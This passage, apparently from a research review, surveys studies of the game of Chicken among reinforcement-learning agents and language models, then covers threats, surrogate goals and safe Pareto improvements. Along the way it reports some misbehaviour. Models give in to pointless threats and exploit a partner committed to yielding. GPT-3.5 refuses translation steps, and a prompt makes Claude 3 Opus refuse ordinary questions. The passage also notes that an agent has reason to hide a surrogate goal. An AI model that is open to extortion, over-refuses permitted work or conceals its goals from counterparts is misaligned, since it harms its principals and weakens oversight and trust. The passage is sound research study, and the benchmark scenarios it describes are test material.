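Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) dropped this bonus for winners in *Melting Pot 2.0*. After a meeting, both players leave briefly and return with one token of each colour. This means nobody can be a pure hawk, since a player that collects five hawk tokens still stands firm only 6/7 of the time. They also split the game into eight-player and two-player versions. In the two-player version, trained partners usually meet more than 50 times per episode.

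### Scores with familiar and unfamiliar partners

Leibo and colleagues trained groups of eight agents together for a billion steps. Self-interested agents learned from their own rewards, while "prosocial" agents learned from the group's average reward. The researchers then stopped the agents' learning and placed them among bots with fixed behavior.

The table gives average total payoffs per episode for agents trained with A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The last column shows the score of an agent trained on the test itself, as a rough upper limit.

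| Partners | Self-interested | Prosocial | Trained on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only agents from the same training group | 15.6 | 23.8 | – |
| Seven constant doves | 70.2 | 26.4 | 98.9 |
| Four bots, each a hawk or a dove | 15.6 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| Three constant hawks | 11.9 | 11.1 | 14.1 |
| Seven bots that look for doves to exploit | 14.1 | 7.7 | 14.3 |
| Six bots that punish after one offence | 30.1 | 15.6 | 36.4 |

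The prosocial agents did about 50% better than the self-interested agents when each group played among themselves, but worse in every test with strangers. When three of the eight players were hawks, the prosocial agents' average fell by more than half, from 23.8 to 11.1. Among seven doves, where a player should always stand firm, they earned barely more than they had in their own group.

The self-interested agents scored 70.2 among the doves. Each meeting is worth at most 5, so they must have averaged at least 14 meetings per episode. This was possible because winners stay in the game and keep their tokens.

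The self-interested agents did as well in the test with a mixture of hawks and doves as the agent trained on that test, which suggests that they adapted to their partners or chose them with some care. This test is more informative than scores from self-play or from play within a training group, which an agent could earn through a habit that suits that group. It is also more informative than the dove test, where an agent could do well by standing firm regardless of what others do.

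Each algorithm had only one training run in this world, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The large gap among doves is more trustworthy because it also appeared with the other two algorithms (72.4 against 21.2, and 76.7 against 33.7). Against hawks, however, the prosocial versions of those two algorithms did slightly better than the self-interested ones. The scores also don't measure how often agents collided, since an agent can score badly either by crashing or by meeting few partners.

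A principal might also care how the other players fare. The prosocial agents greatly increased the bots' average payoff, but the gains were somewhat uneven because not every bot found a prosocial agent to exploit.

### Partners that punish

The punishing bots yield until another player stands firm against them, then try to stand firm against everyone for the rest of the episode. Even among these bots, self-interested agents earned about twice as much as prosocial agents.

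The payoffs may explain this. An agent that stands firm against a dove earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Afterwards it can yield to the punisher and get 2 instead of 3, so it loses only 1 in each later meeting. The offender loses overall only if it has more than two such meetings, and episodes in the 2021 version typically have only about four rounds of collecting and meeting. In the two-player version, the same offence at the start of an episode could reduce the offender's payoff by about 50.

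Agapiou and colleagues added bots that tolerate one or two offences before punishing, and others that play tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, an agent does best when it and the bot take turns standing firm. The agent then scores 5 and 2 alternately, an average of 3.5, compared with 3 if both always yield.

Another of their bots stands firm until the agent punishes it, then switches to tit-for-tat. To punish it, the agent must accept a collision, which scores 0 instead of the 2 for yielding. If one collision is enough, taking turns afterwards adds 1.5 per meeting, so two meetings more than make up for the loss. Against a constant hawk, a collision achieves nothing. The two bots behave alike until someone stands firm against them, so an agent can't tell which one it is facing without risking a crash.

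Self-interested agents again did better on average than prosocial ones across the newer suite, but prosocial agents did best in some worlds, including those based on the prisoner's dilemma.

### Training with a wider range of partners

Training agents with varied partners is one way to prepare them for strangers. In *RPM*, Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) saved copies of their agents throughout training and sorted them by score. Each episode had a 50% chance of starting with random picks from this collection in place of all the current agents. This gave the agents experience with partners of many skill levels.

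The researchers then tested a single agent among seven constant doves in the 2021 version of Chicken. Their method clearly beat the alternatives. A form of self-play that also used saved copies averaged over 20, a method that randomly distorts the agent's visual input averaged about 15, and two others did little better than random play. These scores are much lower than the 70.2 in the table above, but the agents had much less training.

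The result shows that varied training helped agents take advantage of partners who yield. Qiu and colleagues used only this one test for Chicken, so it's unclear whether the agents would recognise partners who stand firm. An agent that always stood firm would also pass easily, but it would crash repeatedly with partners who did the same.

### Agents trained under different ideas of fairness

Two agents that are both willing to cooperate can still clash if they have learned different ideas of a fair outcome. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in bargaining games similar to Chicken.

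In one of them, Bach or Stravinsky, two players prefer different concerts, but both get 0 if they go to different ones. Insisting on one's favourite is like standing firm in Chicken, and accepting the other's favourite is like yielding. As in Chicken, both players lose if both insist, but here they also get 0 if both yield, because each goes to the concert the other wanted.

If the game is symmetric, the players can choose a concert by tossing a coin, which is fair by any impartial standard. Stastny and colleagues made the game asymmetric, so that one concert gave the higher total payoff and the other gave more to the worse-off player. Two reasonable principals could disagree about which concert was fair and train their agents accordingly.

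Some agents used a form of tit-for-tat. During training, each learned a way to cooperate that was best by a chosen standard of fairness, and a separate way to punish. During play, it cooperated until it detected a violation by its partner, then switched to punishing.

Agents that had trained together cooperated well. When the researchers matched agents from separate training runs, the results were slightly worse if both had the same standard, and much worse if their standards differed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has one obvious way to cooperate, agents usually still cooperated with partners from other runs.

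LOLA learners also failed in the concert game, although they had not been given a standard of fairness. Different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs couldn't agree when they were paired. According to Stastny and colleagues, unmodified LOLA learners would have the same trouble in the symmetric game, so a coin toss would help only if the agents can use it to choose a concert.

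Punishment caused a further problem in a game where two agents collect coins on a grid. They can pick up a shared coin together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one of them more. Under an egalitarian standard, the agent that benefits less may sometimes take a coin of its own. An agent trained to maximise the total payoff classified some of these moves as cheating and punished them. This doesn't happen in self-play, where both agents have the same standard.

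As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable standards. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list, and it punished only real cheating. In the concert game, agents then failed to coordinate only if their lists had nothing in common. The method required people to write the lists and agents to know each other's payoffs, which real-world rivals may not know.

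A flexible agent can also be exploited. If it accepts either of two standards, it will follow whichever one an inflexible partner uses. In the concert game, choosing the lists is therefore another game of Chicken between the principals, like choosing between naive and LOLA learners. If both agents are flexible, each principal gets its favourite outcome about half the time. If only one is flexible, the inflexible agent's principal gets its favourite every time. If neither is flexible and their standards differ, both principals get nothing.

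Self-play can't help a principal choose, because an inflexible agent coordinates perfectly well with copies of itself.

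## Language models playing Chicken as a stated game

The agents in the last few sections learned Chicken by playing it. A language model has already formed most of its habits in training when the experimenter gives it a written description of the game, so even its first move depends on how that description is written.

### From payoff table to prompt

Affonso gave models the payoffs as sentences instead of a table. With Hutter's payoffs, one sentence might read, "If you choose J and the other player chooses F, you get 0 points and they get 40." The prompt also stated the number of rounds.

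Even neutral letters can introduce bias, because a model may favour one letter or the option listed first. Affonso therefore drew one of six pairs of letters for each game and shuffled the order of the two options in every round. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses four counterbalanced forms of each of the 144 basic two-player, two-action games.

This bias is especially misleading in Chicken. Two copies of a model that always picks the first option will yield to each other if yielding is listed first and crash if it is listed second. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models both on stories and on bare payoffs with options called "Action A" and "Action B", contains a likely example. In one game, one option is best for both players whatever the other does. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, chose it in all 28 stories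 and in none of the 28 bare versions. In a bare game that rewards matching, its two copies matched every time. The model was probably giving the same letter almost regardless of the payoffs. In bare Chicken, its copies almost never split into one firm player and one yielder, and its score fell to 24%, from 71% in the stories. The low score may reflect only which letter stood for standing firm, rather than recklessness.

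The setting in which a game is presented also matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how Lorè and Heydari (2023) distinguished reasoning about a game's structure from responding to its setting, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship. An experimenter who uses only one setting can't tell the two apart.

A prompt can also give the model a goal. In *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs*, Huh and Mohapatra (2025) built prompts for Chicken and other games that could include goals such as reaching a Nash equilibrium or maximising everyone's welfare. These goals conflict in Chicken, because mutual yielding usually maximises total welfare but isn't an equilibrium. Some prompts also let models talk before they choose, as in a three-player version of Chicken in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit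 Traits* (2026), where they exchange messages of under 25 words.

### Twenty-five models in ten-round games

Affonso's battery of games includes an ordinary version of Chicken and a high-stakes version with a larger penalty for colliding. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies, five times per pairing. Nine other, more advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played only the fixed strategies, once each. Four of the fixed strategies were specific to Chicken, and three could be used in any game.

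Affonso reports a risk-taking index for 25 models. The supplement defines it as the share of rounds in the Chicken games in which a model took the risky option, standing firm. The index leaves out two games about sending signals, which the battery puts in the same category as Chicken. Twenty of the models stood firm in fewer than 9% of rounds. The index combines the ordinary and high-stakes versions of Chicken, so it doesn't show whether a worse collision made models more cautious.

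Affonso describes the payoffs of the two versions only in words, so the mixed equilibrium can't be calculated from the paper. But according to the formula for the break-even probability, players at the mixed equilibrium would stand firm 9% of the time if the loss from a collision, compared with yielding, were about ten times the gain from standing firm against a player who yields. The high-stakes version could have such payoffs. With Hutter's payoffs, the equilibrium rate is 25%, so a rate of 9% would be very cautious.

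A low rate of standing firm is also not a best reply to other cautious players. Suppose a model stands firm 9% of the time on Hutter's table, whoever it meets. Two copies of it would each average 27.9 per round, close to the 30 for mutual yielding, and would collide in less than 1% of rounds. An opponent that always stands firm would average 33.7 against it. The model gains nothing by standing firm against that opponent. It would average −2.7, slightly worse than the 0 it would get by always yielding, and would have about a 61% chance of at least one collision in ten rounds. If the payoff for a collision were −300, the model would average −27. Real models may stand firm less often once they see that the opponent never yields.

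The index also suggests that models passed up easy gains. At least four of the nine advanced models must be among the 20 with low scores. If even one of a model's seven possible opponents always yielded, fully exploiting it would have raised the model's index to about 0.14.

Models varied far more in the ten games that Affonso classes as cooperation games, which include four prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Eight models cooperated less than 30% of the time, and at least three of these must have had low risk-taking scores in Chicken. Affonso suggests that training which penalises extreme outputs may explain the caution. A simpler explanation is that a model that maximises only its own payoff will defect in the prisoner's dilemma but may well yield in Chicken.

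### Chicken in high-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on situations in which an AI might advise a government, a company or a hospital. They had GPT-5.1 turn suitable entries from a public catalogue of AI risks into stories, each with the structure of one of six games. They then used the same model to remove stories that were unrealistic or had the wrong structure. This left 1,535 scenarios, including 379 games of Chicken.

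Each story is told in the first person and describes the outcomes in words, without numbers. The model reads the story in two separate conversations, once from each player's side, and recommends an action each time, so neither answer can influence the other. The researchers then combine the two answers into the outcome of a single round.

The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of scenarios across all six games and in 77% of Chicken scenarios. The Chicken figure is hard to interpret because a one-sided outcome has the same total payoff as mutual yielding in a third of those scenarios, and a higher total in another 6%. GPT-5.1 also invented the payoffs, and different numbers with the same ranking would often have changed which outcome had the highest total.

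Two of the other measures are more useful here. One counts outcomes that are best for the worse-off player, which in Chicken means mutual yielding. The other counts pure equilibria, in which exactly one player yields. Whatever remains is a collision or an invalid answer. The table gives these shares for ten of the models and the average for all 15, along with how often both copies cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma:

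| Model | Both yield | One yields | Collision or invalid | Both cooperate in prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 1% | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 3% | 0% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 2% | 3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 93% | 6% | 1% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 8% | 1% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 8% | 2% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79% | 17% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59% | 25% | 16% | 49% |
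| Grok 4.1 Fast | 40% | 39% | 21% | 2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 31% | 42% | 27% |
| *All 15 models* | 77% | 13% | 10% | 47% |

Most of the larger models almost always yielded, even when they rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. DeepSeek V3.2 showed this contrast most clearly. But Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3 8B stood firm often enough to collide in a substantial share of scenarios.

Grok's results also show a problem with self-play. Grok stood firm in about 40% of its answers, so two copies choosing independently would have split into one firm player and one yielder in 48% of scenarios. They did so in only 39%. Presumably some stories make standing firm more attractive than others, and two copies that read the same story from opposite sides tend to react the same way, which makes collisions more likely in Chicken.

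Cobben and colleagues also paired different models by combining answers they had already collected. In Chicken this barely changed the average score, but it lowered the scores of most of the cautious models by 5 to 8 points and raised Qwen3 8B's by 19. Qwen3 8B collided less often because its partners were more likely to yield. Since the score is based on total payoff, the increase doesn't mean Qwen3 8B took the larger share.

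### What happens when the story is removed

Presenting a game as bare payoffs instead of a story made a large difference in the prisoner's dilemma but little in Chicken. On average over the 14 models tested both ways, the share of outcomes with the best total fell by 47 percentage points in the prisoner's dilemma and rose by 2 in Chicken. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated with its copy in 98% of the prisoner's dilemma stories and in none of the bare versions, while its score in Chicken rose from 92% to 94%.

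The difference makes sense if bare numbers lead a model to work out its own best move. In the prisoner's dilemma that move is always to defect, while in Chicken the large negative number for a collision is a reason for caution. Cobben and colleagues also used a language model to classify the written reasoning of four models, and found that the models reasoned about preventing a catastrophe more often in Chicken than in any other game.

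The average change in Chicken was small, but some models changed a lot. Without a story, Grok's score rose from 54% to 92%, and one-sided outcomes almost disappeared. Something in the stories had made Grok stand firm, perhaps the rivalry between companies or states that many of them describe. Qwen3 8B's score, by contrast, fell by 11 points.

Adding payoffs to the stories had a different effect from replacing the stories with payoffs. Across the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken combined, the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff fell by about 11 percentage points, and the share that were equilibria rose by about 8. The change was concentrated in a few models, including the GPT-5 family. These figures are weak evidence about Chicken alone because they combine two games in which bare payoffs had very different effects.

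### When the other side promises to yield

Cobben and colleagues also tried to improve outcomes by adding a few sentences to each prompt, but two of the five additions made outcomes in Chicken much worse. Across six models, a private message in which the other party said what it would do raised the collision rate from 6% to 26%, and a statement that the other party had signed a binding contract raised it to 38%.

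In most Chicken scenarios, the promise was to yield. A player who believes such a promise does best by standing firm, and both copies received one in these runs. The contract had a larger effect than the message, as commitment theory would predict, since a binding contract is more credible.

These collisions are partly a product of the design, however. Each copy was told that the other was bound by a contract but not that it was bound itself. If both contracts had been real, both parties would have yielded or paid a penalty. The 38% figure is better evidence that models exploit an opponent committed to yielding than that contracts cause collisions.

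The most successful addition across all six games was a recommendation from a trusted mediator, which raised the share of outcomes with the highest total payoff by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, though, the mediator nearly always advised both players to yield. A self-interested model could have gained by ignoring this advice, so a model that followed it was being obedient or cautious.

### Ten open models in single rounds

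The widest differences between models come from Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, who studied how a company might choose a model to play on its behalf. They ran ten models with downloadable weights against one another in five games. Each pair played 300 separate single rounds of Chicken, with no memory of earlier ones. Scores run from 0 for a collision to 100 for standing firm against a yielder:

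| Model | Average score in Chicken |
|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 84.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 24B | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 |

Neither size nor generation explains the difference in behavior among the three Granite models. All three are from the same generation, yet the 8B version (8 billion parameters) stood firm in 96% of rounds and the other two never did.

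Yielding scored well here, and the reason can be roughly worked out from the scores. The 3B version of Granite never stood firm, so its 87.5 averages its payoffs from mutual yielding and from yielding to firm opponents. Mutual yielding must therefore have been worth at least 87.5, so standing firm against a yielder could add at most 12.5. The 8B version's lower score implies that about three in ten of its opponents also stood firm. Together, these figures imply a break-even probability of one in eight or less. Yielding was clearly the better choice against this group, but the 8B version would have come first in a group of ten models like the 3B version.

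Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that chose a model for each round. One used Thompson sampling, which tries all the options but increasingly favours those that have scored well. It averaged 87.4 in Chicken against fixed opponents. Choosing with full knowledge of how each model did against each opponent gave 88.9. Identifying the opponent added very little, as expected when beating an opponent that yields brings only a small gain. It would help considerably more with payoffs like Hutter's.

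Such comparisons also need a lot of data. In their analysis, the share of differences between models that they could detect levelled off only after about 150 independent runs per pairing. In Affonso's study, each advanced model played at most 14 ten-round games of Chicken, and rounds within a game aren't independent. The study's broad finding of caution may be sound, but it has too little data to rank those models reliably.

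### Why the studies disagree

Most of Affonso's models stood firm in less than 9% of rounds. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, the average rate of standing firm was at most about 17%, and in Mammadli and colleagues' single rounds, individual models' rates ranged from 0% to 96%. The results differ partly because the studies included different models. Mammadli and colleagues used only open models with up to 70 billion parameters, while the other two studies included the leading commercial models of the time.

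A change of generation can't be the whole explanation, because all three studies tested the same model, Llama 3.3 70B. It stood firm in at most about 6% of its answers in Cobben and colleagues' stories. But it probably stood firm most of the time in Mammadli and colleagues' rounds, since it scored almost the same as the 8B version of Granite.

The payoffs are an unlikely explanation too, because a break-even probability of one in eight or less should have made the model more cautious in Mammadli and colleagues' game. Removing the story could account for part of the gap. When Cobben and colleagues gave Llama only the payoffs, it stood firm somewhat more often, but still in no more than 28% of its answers. The remaining possible explanation is the rest of the prompt, since Cobben and colleagues asked for advice on a grave decision, whereas Mammadli and colleagues had the model play a game for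 points. Mammadli and colleagues also call standing firm "daring", and if their prompt used that word, it could have encouraged the model to do it. To settle the question, someone would have to run the same model with each study's prompt and the same payoffs.

Model generations differ less in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma. In Cobben and colleagues' stories, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 yielded to their copies in Chicken 91%, 93% and 97% of the time, while their rates of mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma were 79%, 44% and 59%. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano yielded to its copy in Chicken only 59% of the time, so a company that switches to a cheaper model may see a bigger change in behavior than one that upgrades.

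Developers have released newer models than those that played in the three studies. Cobben and colleagues used one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only to classify the older models' reasoning. The providers of Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro withdrew them before the researchers could repeat their runs, so nobody can now check whether Grok's unusual firmness would recur.

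## Whether language models give in to threats

Threats rarely come with explicit payoffs, so a language model advising the target has to work out from the wording how bad the harm would be and how likely the threatener is to carry out the threat.

Suppose a company demands $600 from a restaurant owner and threatens to spread rumours that would cost him $2,000 in business if he refuses. If this is the only demand he will ever face, he should pay when the chance that the company will follow through is above 600/2,000, or 30%. This threshold is like the break-even probability in Chicken, with paying as yielding and a collision happening if he refuses and the company spreads the rumours. A model could reasonably dismiss the threat as a bluff because spreading rumours costs the company money, or take it seriously because the company has a reputation for carrying out threats to protect.

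### A dataset of 101 threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, presented language models with 101 threats. In one scenario, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about David's popular restaurant unless he buys an expensive listing in its online directory, which he has already declined. The scenario states the fee and roughly what spreading the rumours would cost ScamCo. In another, a general demands control of the national treasury and threatens a coup. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most of them.

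The model could either give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often it gave in. This sample gives a rough estimate for any single scenario, since a model that gives in half the time would give in fewer than 8 or more than 12 times in about a quarter of such samples. Averages over all the scenarios are more reliable.

Each scenario also had two altered versions. In one, ScamCo threatens to burn the same amount of its own money, and in the other, to spend it on something pointless, such as baking pineapple pizzas. Nobody should pay to prevent the pizzas, so this version tests whether a model weighs the harm or reacts to anything phrased as a threat.

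### What the models did by default

In preliminary trials, some models tended never to give in to threats. Models also sometimes gave in to pointless threats, and even strong models often gave in to these as readily as to real ones.

Never giving in can be a sensible policy if threateners know about it beforehand. Giving in to pointless threats is harder to defend, because anyone could then get money from the model by threatening to do anything. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from the training text, where threats that seem pointless are rare and usually have a point. If a character demands $100 and threatens to bake very salty bread otherwise, the other character probably has a reason to want to prevent it.

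Either habit would have spoiled the main experiment, which required models that give in to some threats and not others. The researchers therefore rewrote the prompt to tell the models that giving in is sometimes rational, that they should never give in to silly, empty or trivial threats, and that they should always give in to highly effective ones. They added examples of each kind: a parent should ignore a child who threatens to ban them from watching television, but should pay a kidnapper $50,000.

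The models' answers became more varied, but the later rates show how models apply these instructions, not how they behave without them. A company that deployed the same models with an ordinary prompt could see very different behaviour.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but the study used older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which date from 2023 and early 2024. Current models may have neither habit. Each threat was also a single message, so the study doesn't cover threats exchanged over many turns.

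### Making refused threats harmless

The main experiment tested surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose David lets an AI agent deal with ScamCo, which would have to spend $100 to spread the rumours. He instructs the agent to treat ScamCo burning $100 of its own money as just as bad as ScamCo spending $100 on rumours. ScamCo can now threaten to burn the money instead. If the agent gives in, David pays $600 as before. If the agent refuses and ScamCo burns the money, ScamCo loses $100 and David loses nothing.

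Assume that the agent gives in to 60% of threats and that ScamCo carries out 30% of those the agent refuses. The average results per threat are:

| | Threat to spread rumours | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| David's loss | $600 | $360 |
| ScamCo's gain | $348 | $348 |

David still loses money to extortion, but he no longer suffers when the agent refuses. ScamCo does equally well with either threat.

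This works only if the agent cares equally about both harms, which means treating the burning of $100 as a $2,000 loss, the damage ScamCo could have done with the money. If the agent treated the burning as a $100 loss, it would never pay $600 to prevent it, and ScamCo would go back to threatening rumours. If the agent treated it as a $10,000 loss, it would pay every time. David would then lose $600 per threat, as he did originally, but ScamCo's gain would rise from $348 to $600, giving it a reason to make more threats.

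ScamCo also has to believe that the agent has this goal. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, pointed out that a threatener acts on its beliefs about the target's goals, so if it thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, it will threaten the original goal. The target still cares about that goal and responds as before, so it is no worse off than without the surrogate. However, an agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because a threatener can't exploit a goal it doesn't know about. Baumann therefore suggested announcing the change before making it.

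An agent committed to never giving in would save David the $600 fee whenever ScamCo threatened him, and ScamCo would probably stop making threats. But ScamCo would lose income, so it might discourage such commitments by punishing David through something he really cares about. A surrogate goal leaves ScamCo's prospects unchanged, so it gives ScamCo no such reason to punish him. David also avoids having to estimate how strong ScamCo's position is, which he would need to do if he offered it a fixed sum to leave him alone.

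### Three ways to give a model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues compared three main methods for getting a model to give in to each money-burning threat exactly as often as it would to the corresponding ordinary threat.

In the simplest method, the researchers used a single prompt to explain surrogate goals to the model and tell it to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener the same as $1,000 spent on harming the user. They also gave it labelled examples so that it would not apply the rule to cases such as a letter full of cash accidentally catching fire.

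The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (trained it further on examples of the desired behaviour) on 69 of the scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they trained the model to give money-burning threats the same answers it had given to the matching ordinary threats. This worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

The remaining method used three steps, each in a separate conversation:

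1. Detection: the model decides whether someone is threatening to burn their own money.
2. Translation: if so, the model rewrites the scenario with an ordinary threat that would cost the threatener the same amount.
3. Response: the model reads the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

The separate conversations keep the model from reasoning that burning money is harmless. In the response step, the only threat in the prompt is ScamCo's threat to spread rumours. If detection and translation are perfect, the model must give in at the same rate as it would to an ordinary threat. If all three steps take place in one conversation, the original threat is still in the context, and the model might refuse more often because burning money hurts nobody.

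### Accuracy and side effects

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses most closely. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the single prompt did much worse. This ranking was the same across the models tested.

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing how often the model gave in to ordinary threats before the change with how often it gave in to money-burning threats after it. They averaged the squared difference between the two rates, so a value of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. With 20 answers to each version, a model that gives in to both half the time will typically show a gap of about 16 points from sampling noise alone, so they subtracted the expected noise. After this correction, fine-tuning and the three-step method had no detectable effect on responses to ordinary threats, but the single prompt changed them noticeably.

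Under the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats and gave valid answers to only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models may refuse less often, but a safety rule against writing threats could interfere with a method meant to make threats less harmful.

A surrogate goal should also leave the agent's other behaviour alone. David wouldn't want his agent to campaign against an artist who burns banknotes as a protest. The researchers therefore wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, and measured how much each method changed the model's choices:

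| Method | Approximate change in choices |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Single prompt, with written reasoning | slightly over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | about 9 |
| Single prompt, without written reasoning | over 10 |

The three-step method does well here because, if the model detects no money-burning threat, it receives the original question with nothing added. The single prompt is always present, so it can affect unrelated work. It made Claude 3 Opus score much worse on standard tests of ability, mostly because the model refused more questions. GPT-4 scored no worse, but it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about its goals and character. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on ability test scores.

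The three-step method looks best overall, since it is nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and interferes less. The experiment showed that a model can treat two kinds of threat alike, but because the threats were fixed pieces of text, it could not test whether a threatener would notice and switch to the harmless kind. Equal treatment was also easy to define because the only choices were to give in or refuse. If David could answer the rumours with his own advertising campaign, it would be unclear what the equivalent response to burning money is.

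### Will threateners switch?

A threatener that does equally well with either threat has no reason to prefer the harmless one, which targets the surrogate goal. It may also be unaware of that goal or doubt that the agent really has it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to give in to ordinary threats. This gives an informed threatener a reason to target the surrogate goal instead. But if a threatener overlooks that goal, the agent will refuse more ordinary threats and the principal will suffer more real harm.

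The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, proposes a different incentive in its 2026 research agenda. The agent could respond to a slightly cheaper surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary threat. For example, David's agent might respond to a threat to burn $95 as it would to a threat to spend $100 on rumours. ScamCo would then save $5 whenever it carried out a refused threat, which compensates it for the risk that the agent doesn't really care about burnt money. The discount also makes threats slightly more profitable, so it should be small.

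A threatener might also combine the two threats to increase the pressure. Baumann recommended a surrogate goal with no upper limit, so that a threatener can increase the pressure without threatening the original goal. Money has this property, since ScamCo can always threaten to burn more.

### Will there be more threats?

Even a perfectly matched surrogate goal can encourage threats if threatening the surrogate is safer for the threatener. ScamCo could face a lawsuit for spreading false rumours, but probably not for burning its own money. If the agent gives in equally often to both threats, some companies that would never have risked spreading rumours may start threatening to burn money. Baumann argued that a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive, but recognised that this is difficult because costs and laws change and differ between threateners. The agent could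 include the expected legal costs in the cost of the ordinary threat, but it would have to estimate them.

David may also want his agent to refuse more often once he knows that refusals won't hurt him. ScamCo would then earn less from threats to burn money and could go back to threatening to spread rumours. This resembles insured people taking more risks, and it also affects the more general agreements that grew out of surrogate goals.

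### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) generalised the idea to games that each principal plays through a delegate. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The improvement is safe if it holds however the delegates would have played, so the principals don't have to predict the outcome or agree on a fair one.

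Their main example contains a game of Chicken. Two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. If both send armies to enforce their demands, they fight a devastating war. The countries could agree on new instructions under which neither commission may raise an army, but each must treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war:

| | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs the commissions act on | What the countries actually get |
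|---|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| One demands, one yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. If they play the mixed equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time and they clash in one case out of 16. Each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1 because the clashes are now harmless.

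An ordinary peace deal might fail because each country may expect the other to back down. Each would then expect a payoff of 2 and reject any compromise. The new instructions don't affect who wins, so both countries can accept them while still expecting to win. Each country's instructions must apply only if the other adopts them too, since otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed neighbour.

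The argument assumes that delegates never choose an action if another would do better whatever the opponent does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. Language models may well violate the second assumption, since their play can change with the wording of a game even when the payoffs stay the same. The three-step method is one way to make this assumption hold, because the model decides based on the original version of the problem.

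The example also relies on the countries having a harmless way to clash, which drivers in ordinary Chicken lack. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, found a solution for players who can make binding payments. In a game of Chicken with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and −9, suppose Anna and Ben write their moves on paper instead of driving. If both write "stand firm", they both yield and get 3 each, then pay 12 each to an outside investor. Each ends up with −9, as they would after a real crash, so they have the same reasons for caution.

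The players gain by selling the investor the right to those payments in advance. At the mixed equilibrium, both write "stand firm" in one round out of 36, so the right to receive 24 when that happens is worth 2/3. If Anna and Ben split this price, their average payoff rises from about 2.67 each to 3. This works only if the sale doesn't affect how they play and a payment of money can replace the loss. Two companies in a price war might meet these conditions more easily than two drivers risking their lives.

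### Why would self-interested players agree?

Players may reject a change that would benefit all of them if each fears that accepting it will weaken its position. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) addresses this worry for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

Suppose Anna and Ben each submit a program that would normally stand firm. Each program first checks whether the other is also written to renegotiate, then works out what would happen if both followed their normal plans. If the result is a collision, each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, both stand firm and collide.

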